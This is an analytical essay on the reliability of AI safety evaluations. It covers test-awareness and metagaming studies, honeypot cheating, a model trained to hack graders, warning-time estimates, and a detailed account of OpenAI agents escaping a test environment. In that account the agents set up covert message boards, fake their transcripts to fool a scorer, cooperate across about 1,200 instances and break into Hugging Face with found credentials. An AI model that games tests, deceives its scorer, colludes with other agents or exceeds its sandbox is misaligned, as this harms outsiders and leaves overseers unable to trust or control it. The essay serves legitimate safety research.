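Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, at least while testers infer abilities from behaviour. This is true if an upper bound means proof, but a developer often needs only good reason to think that no likely improvement in elicitation would bring the model to the danger level. For example, after watching text-davinci-003 delete all the files on its own server, Barnes's team could see without a formal upper bound that better prompting wouldn't enable the model to survive on the internet by itself.

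How reassuring a negative result is therefore depends on how far the model fell short of the danger level. The result is reassuring if that gap is much wider than any gain that elicitation has produced before, and the jump from 5 to 100 percent shows how wide it may have to be. A score just below the danger level provides almost no reassurance, and such scores become more common as models approach that level, when the developer most needs to know whether a model is dangerous.

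Tests of behaviour are lopsided in the same way. One clear case of a model disabling a monitor proves that it sometimes does so, but a clean record only puts an upper limit on how often. By a standard statistical rule, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million real tasks. This limit also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test.

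### Predicting the next model

Developers also want to use evaluations to predict what future models will be able to do. They usually look for precursor capabilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. If a model can't yet find simple software flaws, for example, the developer assumes that a somewhat larger model won't be able to take over a well-defended network.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a precursor skill can warn of a dangerous one only if the precursor exists and testers can measure it and spot it in time. The dangerous skill might follow the precursor so closely that both appear between one test and the next. Or the two might arrive together because a single change, such as a better training method or a better way of prompting, produces both. Surprises can also come without more computing power, since better methods can produce a more capable model with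 the same amount.

If a forecast about misuse is wrong, the developer can still test the finished model and withhold it from release, provided nobody steals it. If a model might act against its developers, testing it once it is finished may be too late. Forecasts therefore matter most for this second danger, which is also where Barnett and Thiergart trust evaluations least. They accept that a positive result can usefully mark the latest point at which a developer must act, but they think it unwise to wait until then.

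### Models that recognise the test

All of this would be true even if language models couldn't tell when they were being tested, but increasingly they can. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On transcripts of models working with tools it scored 0.95, close to the human reviewers' 0.996. The models tended to mistake real use for tests. They were good at identifying a test's purpose from a list of options, but less so when they had to come up with it themselves.

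A model that recognises a test may also reason about how the test will be marked, which researchers call metagaming. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and wrote out theories of what the grader wanted. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. OpenAI's report on the GPT-6.2 models has since recorded more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

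Better models are better at noticing that a test is artificial, so a setting that convinced one generation of models may look fake to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the signs that give a test away: inconsistent tool outputs, made-up data, and obstacles that seem placed to provoke a particular reaction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found the reverse of the natural fear that models behave well when they notice a test and worse when they don't. It examined what six models did when they met a warning, restriction or other obstacle in the middle of a long task. It compared their success in a test of heeding warnings with their success in similar situations in real use. The real cases came from logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with personal details removed.

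All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to figures in Infobae, a Spanish-language news site. Depending on the model, they mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of cases from real use.

But the models' lower scores didn't seem to come from noticing the test. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, the results didn't change significantly. Telling them what the evaluation was for changed the results a lot. A correct description of the purpose raised the success rate, and an incorrect one lowered it.

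The wrong guesses show how this might happen. Some models thought the test was about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file for a model to follow. A model should ignore such instructions, so one that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one will ignore it and fail while trying to be safe. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3 percent of the attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8 percent of those where they suspected prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1 percent. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between test and real use.

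The study covers only six models and one test. Its real cases match the test cases only roughly, so part of the gap may come from the real warnings being easier to understand or obey. The percentages for correct and incorrect guesses show only a correlation, since a model that misreads the purpose of a test may also handle warnings worse for other reasons. The experiment in which the researchers stated the purpose is better evidence of cause, because they controlled what each model was told.

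Other results match the fear that models behave better when they are told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, on a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when an added line told it that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

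This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But another finding suggests that low scores can be misleading. Fable 5.2 cheated on very few of the tasks in a wider set of honeypots, and the few cases the automatic grader flagged looked at first like the grader's mistakes. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited the marking in an ordinary programming test with known flaws. A developer that relied on the honeypots would have thought the model was much more honest than it was.

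Anthropic has found something similar by altering a model's internals. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes one of the company's safety reports, in which researchers suppressed a pattern of activity that helped a Claude model tell a test from a conversation. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to above the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Random changes to the internals had much smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the rise came merely from disturbing the model. Hobbhahn also reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it.

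What the models knew about each test can explain why these findings seem to conflict. The line in the Fable experiment announced a test of behaviour, which nearly gave away the answer, while the models in the warning test had to guess the purpose and often guessed wrong. If models try to do what they think a test rewards, a transparent test of good conduct will make them look better than they are, and a confusing one can make them look worse. OpenAI accordingly warns that developers may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use.

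A model can also learn bad habits that appear only when it expects to be graded. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes Hacker Opus, a version of Claude that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It readily hacked and cheated on graded tasks, but when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, as the normal model would. The researchers could get it to go along with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment. Evaluators would therefore misjudge this model if they used only tests that looked like exams, which would make it seem dangerous everywhere, or only tests that looked like ordinary conversations, which would make it seem fine.

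Developers can try to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes removing personal details from a recent model's conversations and having a new model continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools, using a copy of the files and a record of what the real tools returned. This method covers many situations that no tester would have invented, but if the simulated tools contradict themselves, the model may notice that it is being tested.

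OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real work, and with "auditor" agents that use a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. Monitoring caught an agent that turned off security alerts because a user had asked it not to send Slack messages. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, and models inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. But monitors miss some failures, and a rare failure may not occur during monitoring. Business Standard reports that Anthropic also wants parallel arguments for safety, because its models may be recognising tests more often than its researchers can detect.

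### When an imperfect test beats guessing

Defenders can accept nearly all of this and reply that a poor test is still better than none. They are right if the aim is to find faults. A tester who catches a model using someone else's password has learned something true, even if the test missed many other faults. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both benefited from running incomplete alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in its own models.

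The reply also works fairly well for comparing models. In the study of warnings, the models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. An error that is the same for every model doesn't change their ranking, but the gap between test and real use was 10 points for one model and 37 for another. With errors that uneven, a model that leads by 15 points in the test could, in the worst case, be 12 points behind in use. Small differences between test scores are therefore weak evidence about which model is safer, and adding the same correction to every score wouldn't solve the problem.

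Whether an imperfect test is good enough to act on depends on what the developer would do without it. In the invented example, the model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and the test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models. If the test misses a share *m* of dangerous models, testing and following the result is worth 7.2 − 20*m*. Continuing without a test is worth −12, so a developer who would otherwise continue gains from any test that misses less than 96 percent of dangerous models. Stopping is worth 0, so a developer who would otherwise stop gains only if the test misses less than 36 percent.

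An evaluation can easily be "better than guessing" if the alternative is to continue development without one, but the standard is harder to meet if the alternative is a pause. Defenders usually make the first comparison and critics the second. An evaluation can even do harm if a developer drops its other precautions because of a passing result.

Researchers could settle more of this disagreement by measuring *m*. They can build a model with a known fault, as Qi and colleagues did, and see how often the usual tests find it. That gives a miss rate for faults people know how to create, but these may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. Researchers can also compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI has begun to track differences between the two. People outside the company can't easily repeat that comparison because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the best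 evidence comes from private conversations, which developers usually can't share with them.

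## How do evaluations buy time, and how much?

Even an unreliable test can be worth running if it warns of a danger early enough. Evaluations can give a developer time to build safeguards before it needs them. They can also show that a model is still far from dangerous, so the developer can proceed and delay only the models that require it.

Evaluations could save a lot of time. Suppose a developer trains ten models, one of them dangerous, and needs six months to study a model and build safeguards for it. Delaying all ten would take 60 months. If the developer delays only the models that test positive, and the test is right 90 percent of the time, it can expect 0.9 false alarms from the nine safe models and a 90 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. The expected delay is then 1.8 × 6, or 10.8 months. This saves about 49 months but leaves a 10 percent chance that the dangerous model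 gets no delay.

### Setting the alarm early

The length of a warning depends on the size of the safety buffer and how often the developer tests. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute and called for a test at every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test. By the next test, effective compute has grown fourfold, and a further 1.5-fold increase would bring the model to the danger level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year (an invented figure), the buffer would last about nine months, but the developer might not learn that the model had entered it until two months before the end.

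The developer has some control over how much time it has, because its model mostly stops improving once training stops. But better scaffolding can still make a finished model more capable, and rivals can keep training theirs. Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to pause, so an early warning no longer comes with a promise to stop if safeguards aren't ready in time.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels", where it thinks a model may pose severe risks. Under its 2024 framework, as quoted in Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, if a model reached an alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take other measures such as more precise early-warning tests. More precise tests are a sensible response to a crude alert, but running them uses up some of the warning time.

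In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks (quoted in Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within the next few months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards and was putting a response plan in place. This is how an early warning should work, although the evidence that the work sped up is Google's own statement.

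### From a buffer to a number of months

A developer needs to know how fast capability is growing to convert a buffer into months of warning. If capability doubles every *D* months and the danger level is *k* times the level that triggers the alarm, the warning lasts *D* × log₂ *k* months. For example, if the danger began when a model could do 40-hour tasks and the alarm went off at 10-hour tasks, capability would have to double twice, so the warning would last 2*D* months.

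METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while some later estimates were about four months. The developer also has to subtract from the warning time both the time a model might spend above the alarm level before anyone tests it and the time needed to build safeguards. The table uses invented figures of three months between tests and six months to build safeguards.

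| Doubling time | Warning from two doublings | Left after a three-month wait for the next test | Left after six months of building safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 11 months | 5 months to spare |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 1 month short |
| 89 days | About 6 months | About 3 months | About 3 months short |

A shortfall is also an estimate of how long the developer would have to pause. At the fastest rate, the developer could still finish the safeguards in time by halting training for about three months. The buffer shortens the necessary pause but doesn't always eliminate it.

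Testing every month instead of every three months would add two months of warning in the worst case. If capability doubled every four months, that would turn the shortfall into a month to spare. The developer could also lower the alarm level. To get nine months of warning, it would have to set the alarm at about 41 percent of the danger level if capability doubled every seven months, 21 percent if every four months, and 12 percent if every 89 days. A lower alarm level would cause more alarms for models that were nowhere near dangerous.

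Lowering the alarm threshold also compensates poorly for faster progress. If the doubling time halves, the developer has to square *k* to get the same warning time, so an alarm set at a quarter of the danger level has to drop to a sixteenth.

### What could make the warning shorter

This arithmetic assumes smooth growth, but one improvement in how people use a model could cross the whole buffer, even if the developer trains no new model. Newman and colleagues mention a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. A 4.3-fold jump on the scale used for the alarm would be 2.1 doublings, slightly more than the whole buffer in the table. A test score and a time horizon are different scales, so this comparison is only an illustration.

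Progress may also speed up. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), says he has become more worried about AI systems automating AI research, because it would then be difficult to put any limit on the speed of progress. If the first doubling took four months and the second took two, the warning would last six months instead of eight.

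The developer also has to know where the danger level is. If danger begins at half the level the developer assumed, one of the two doublings disappears. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the remaining seven months of warning would be two months too short. A test that understates the model's ability by half has the same effect. Newman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins for this kind of uncertainty, but choosing a wide enough margin requires some idea of how large the errors are.

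### How much warning developers have had

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings give one rough measure of the time between an early threshold and a more serious one. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in February 2026 and first designated a model Critical about seven months later, in September. A developer that needed three months to notice that a model had crossed the first threshold, and then six to prepare for the second, would have been two months late.

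Seven months is a rough measure of how fast the models improved, because OpenAI's thresholds require judgement and it took the precaution of treating the February model as High. The interval is about six months if it ends in August, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra.

OpenAI did improve its safeguards. In its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The drop from 41 to 8.5 percent in requests that got through is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the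 refusals don't have to stop every attack by themselves.

### How quickly tests run out

A developer can't use a test as an alarm if every new model passes it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has had this problem with its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how quickly models began completing them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company. A newer version of the same model then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

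AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. AISI told the model to recover a scrambled version of an administrator's password and gave it no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

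The five-hour figure is the length of the fastest attack, and the median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours. A test gives early warning only for as long as it can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, before they all pass. For OpenAI's newest models that time was zero, because they solved the range when AISI first tried it on them.

GPT-6 Astra had also come out in September, about three months before AISI published the result. OpenAI had already rated it Critical, and Constantin reports that AISI thought its results supported that rating. The test was useful as independent confirmation of the danger, but it came too late to be an early warning.

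The range's limits make it harder to judge how close the models are to succeeding against a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including that nobody responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's setup let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. However, it regards the results as a minimum.

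Tests can be out of date by the time they are built. If capability doubles every seven months, it grows 1.6-fold during five months of work on a test. If it doubles every four months, it grows 2.4-fold, and if it doubles every 89 days, 3.3-fold. At the four-month rate, if a test takes five months to build and should last six months after that, it has to be about 6.7 times as demanding as what the best models can manage when work begins. Painter described a similar problem in early 2025. METR had spent months creating AI research tasks that would take human experts eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours.

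Other testers' evaluations are also running out of room to measure improvement. The security company Irregular's report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model average scores of 100 percent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94 and 85 percent. On evasion, the scores were 52 and 51 percent, so those tests could still detect an improvement. A developer could keep using the evasion tests while replacing the others. A score of 100 percent shows only that a model has passed the end of the scale, so the developer can't use it to work out how many doublings are left.

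Forecasts can't fully make up for missing tests. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, AISI found that cyber capabilities had grown faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year. A developer that planned its safeguards around those forecasts would have had less time than it expected.

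### How long one developer can hold a danger back

Keeping a dangerous model private protects the public only until someone else releases an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so its developer can't recall it after release.

Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leading developer's alarm goes off at a quarter of the danger level. Closed models would reach the danger level eight months after the alarm, and open-weight models after twelve. If the leader paused training while everyone else continued, its own model would stay below the danger level for as long as the pause lasted, but the public would still face the danger from the twelfth month.

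The lag also gives defenders a little more time. In this example, once the first closed model became dangerous, software companies and hospitals would have four months to fix their systems before anyone could download a similar one. They could use that time only if they knew about the danger, which is a good reason to publish a positive result even when the developer doesn't release the model.

Epoch's four-month estimate is for the gap in general capability, and the gap in hacking or biology may be different. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI forecasts open-weight models may have cyber abilities comparable to the Astra models' in 2027. This is compatible with Epoch's estimate, since four months after GPT-6 Astra's September release would be January.

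### What developers do with the time

Critics reply that warning time helps only as much as people use it. Painter gives some evidence that companies do. In his experience, writing down which safeguards a future model will need leads companies to hire people and spend money on security and safety that they otherwise wouldn't. Leaders who had treated that work as separate from their main business may see that it could delay their next model. According to Karnofsky's primer, Anthropic has said that its safety and security teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of preparing for its ASL-3 threshold in time.

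But hiring people doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will be ready. Painter mentions a concern that a company with 30 employees might have to stop all its other work to meet the strictest security requirements. He also says that developers may need to show that a model is aligned or that they can control it, which might not be technically possible yet. For those safeguards, nobody can replace the table's invented six months with a real estimate. If the work takes five years, even the slowest rate of progress in the table leaves the developer almost four years short, and only a pause or a research breakthrough could make up the difference.

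Because models are approaching the thresholds, Newman and colleagues conclude that developers must learn to refuse to release models, and that independent bodies should help set the thresholds and monitor how close models are to them. Google's early warning in 2025 gave it a reason to speed up work on its safeguards. But if a model had reached the critical level before those safeguards were finished, the warning would have protected people only if Google had been willing to hold that model back.

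## Would evaluations catch a warning shot, and would anyone act on it?

Defenders of the detection-first strategy hope for warning shots as well as early positive test results, because an incident may persuade people who would never read the test reports that can warn developers. They rely on three premises: dangerous behaviour will appear in a weaker form before a catastrophic one, testing will reveal the weaker form, and people who can do something about it will respond in time.

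A detection-first strategy can fail in any one of three ways. A model might behave well until it is able to do serious harm, testers might measure the wrong thing, or a company might understand the evidence and continue anyway.

### Smoke and fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, doubts that people will respond to a warning shot. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a psychology experiment in which a room slowly fills with smoke. Students who were alone in the room responded 75 percent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish.

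In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when they hear an alarm because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody will laugh at them for leaving.

He argued that AI has no such alarm and probably won't get one, partly because five years before an important technology arrives, even experts often think it is decades away. In MetaFilter's *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a discussion of the essay, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem because it had been "ten years away" for much longer than the reader had been alive. But past false predictions also give people a reason to ignore a correct one.

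A warning shot is different from a fire alarm. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a warning shot. An AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if people widely agreed that human-level reasoning would soon follow. People have proposed many such signals, including chess, Go and the Turing test, and AI has passed them without any general agreement that it was time to act. An incident can therefore be strong evidence of danger and still leave people waiting for one another to act.

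In her 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, *Beyond fire alarms*, the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that the fire alarm was the wrong model for public concern about AI, and that groups held back by fear of embarrassment have other ways to start acting. An if-then commitment might be one of them, because an employee who speaks up would be following an agreed procedure and have less reason to worry about looking foolish.

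Some people in AI safety think evaluation scores may alarm only those who were already worried. A high score on a test of AI research skills frightens someone who thinks automated research could get out of control, but means little to anyone else. They expect demonstrations and real incidents to do more to change minds. Others reply that many people dismiss the danger because it sounds like science fiction, and would stop doing so once AI was visibly doing AI research. Even then, seeing the work would probably persuade them more than the score would.

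### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the best test so far of all three premises. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, copies of its models that were using software tools to complete tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the problem back to May, when the company was training agents on tasks that some of them had no proper way to complete.

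On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It tried to hack Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software without going online. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

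On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage. Responders then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control, took Artifactory offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't appreciate the message board or what it meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

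The agents were back on the internet the next day, and had set up a new message board by writing messages in the names of folders. In ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the flaw in the required way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

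OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Greenblatt adds that the agents took under four hours to find a way to work out the flag for any task. They hesitated to use it because they thought the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, but OpenAI had never set up that check.

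The agents therefore organised a search for ways to fool the scorer. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Others found agents with little time left and recruited them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing. Some worked on faking their transcripts. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators studied, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed larger fakes.

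The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers disclose more credentials, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on those servers. They went from controlling a single process to having administrator access to several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

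About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. In a case quoted in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one agent decided that another agent's actions were malicious and refused to participate.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces an account in which the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to the tests. Because the damage was limited, the attack was a warning shot rather than a catastrophe.

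### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that AI agents ran from beginning to end. The company found the intrusion itself, using a system in which a language model sorts through security alerts. When it published the disclosure, it had told the police but didn't know whose model was responsible for the attack.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that it was the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already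 cancelled them. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

Other incidents came to light later. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They went back to April and happened during badly configured evaluations. In September, the press reported that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health database in June. The table compares the dates, using "by" where the developer may have noticed earlier.

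| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use Artifactory to reach the internet | 26 May | Around 26 May | August |
| OpenAI's agents take control of Artifactory | 26 June | First alert 27 June, full extent 5 July | August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
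| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian health database | June | By 23 September | By 23 September |

OpenAI's agents got administrator access in less than one day, but the company took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with them. The public learned of the Anthropic and Australian incidents only after about three months or more. An attack as fast as the OpenAI break-in could be over long before anyone outside the company knew to respond.

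Hugging Face is also an unusually capable victim. It reconstructed the attack by having AI agents analyse logs of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. A hospital or a small library might never have noticed the intrusion. OpenAI would still have found the stolen credentials through its own alert on 19 July, but it might not have learned everything its agents had done with them.

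### Did testing reveal the danger?

The record from May to July supports the premise that dangerous behaviour appears in a weaker form first. An agent failed to hack Artifactory about two months before the break-in, other agents succeeded within weeks, and by late June they had administrator control. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model that drove most of the attack and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for forbidden routes during training, and training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

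But this is evidence about agents that cheat openly. It doesn't show that a weapons adviser would first cause a smaller disaster, or that a model with a reason to hide its behaviour would reveal a mild version of it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and worries that it may be the last clear one. The agents put a lot of effort into deceiving an automated scorer and very little into deceiving people. She thinks agents that focused on deceiving people instead could have hidden much more.

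Cotra also describes the attack as more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which could compromise the company's security and corrupt later models. One reader doubted that most routes to a takeover would be available so soon. Another thought she meant that only the hidden operation might come within six months. On that reading her forecast is less dramatic, but developers would still have little time to learn to detect such an operation.

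The premise that testing will reveal the danger held up less well. ExploitGym measures how well a model can attack software, so its score did not measure whether the model would stay inside the test. The score might even have hidden the problem. If the agents had submitted the flags they had worked out, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them, and the company would have seen an impressive result on tasks that were partly impossible.

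Security monitoring, an outage and the victim's own defences brought the behaviour to light, but the tests created the conditions for it. The tests ran with safeguards switched off, included impossible tasks and gave the agents a long time to work. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more time to reason. Anthropic's three breaches also happened during evaluations. In this sense testing exposed the danger, but it did so by harming outsiders, which a well-isolated test should have prevented.

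OpenAI argues that its public products are much safer than these test conditions suggest. In early experiments, the instructions and software that accompany a product sometimes cut the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is less reassuring about use inside the company, where researchers often run models without those protections.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate already knowing what to look for, and an alert is useful only if someone acts on it.

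Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The company had at least three good chances to prevent the attack: the internal team's observation in May, the alert of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July. If each had independently had a 50% chance of prompting an effective response, the chance of all three failing would have been one in eight. But they probably weren't independent, because the people who saw the message board lacked the authority to stop the tests or didn't think it was serious enough, and those with the authority didn't know how much it mattered. Extra alarms would have done little good unless that changed.

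Outsiders still can't check everything that happened. OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, excluded its own response from the scope, and could redact non-public information. It didn't pay the investigators, though it gave them free use of its models. They say the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions in drafting the report, but they stand by its conclusions. In the forum discussion of the report, one critic called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to the training that produced it, which could take months.

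### The public response

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier was harsher in his post. He asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US law against hacking, and said that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. His comparison suggests that people's alarm at an incident depends on whom they already distrust.

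Some of the pressure came from employees of AI developers, who signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes the accord as relying on the companies to police themselves. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

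The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The incident therefore can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have given the FTC more to investigate.

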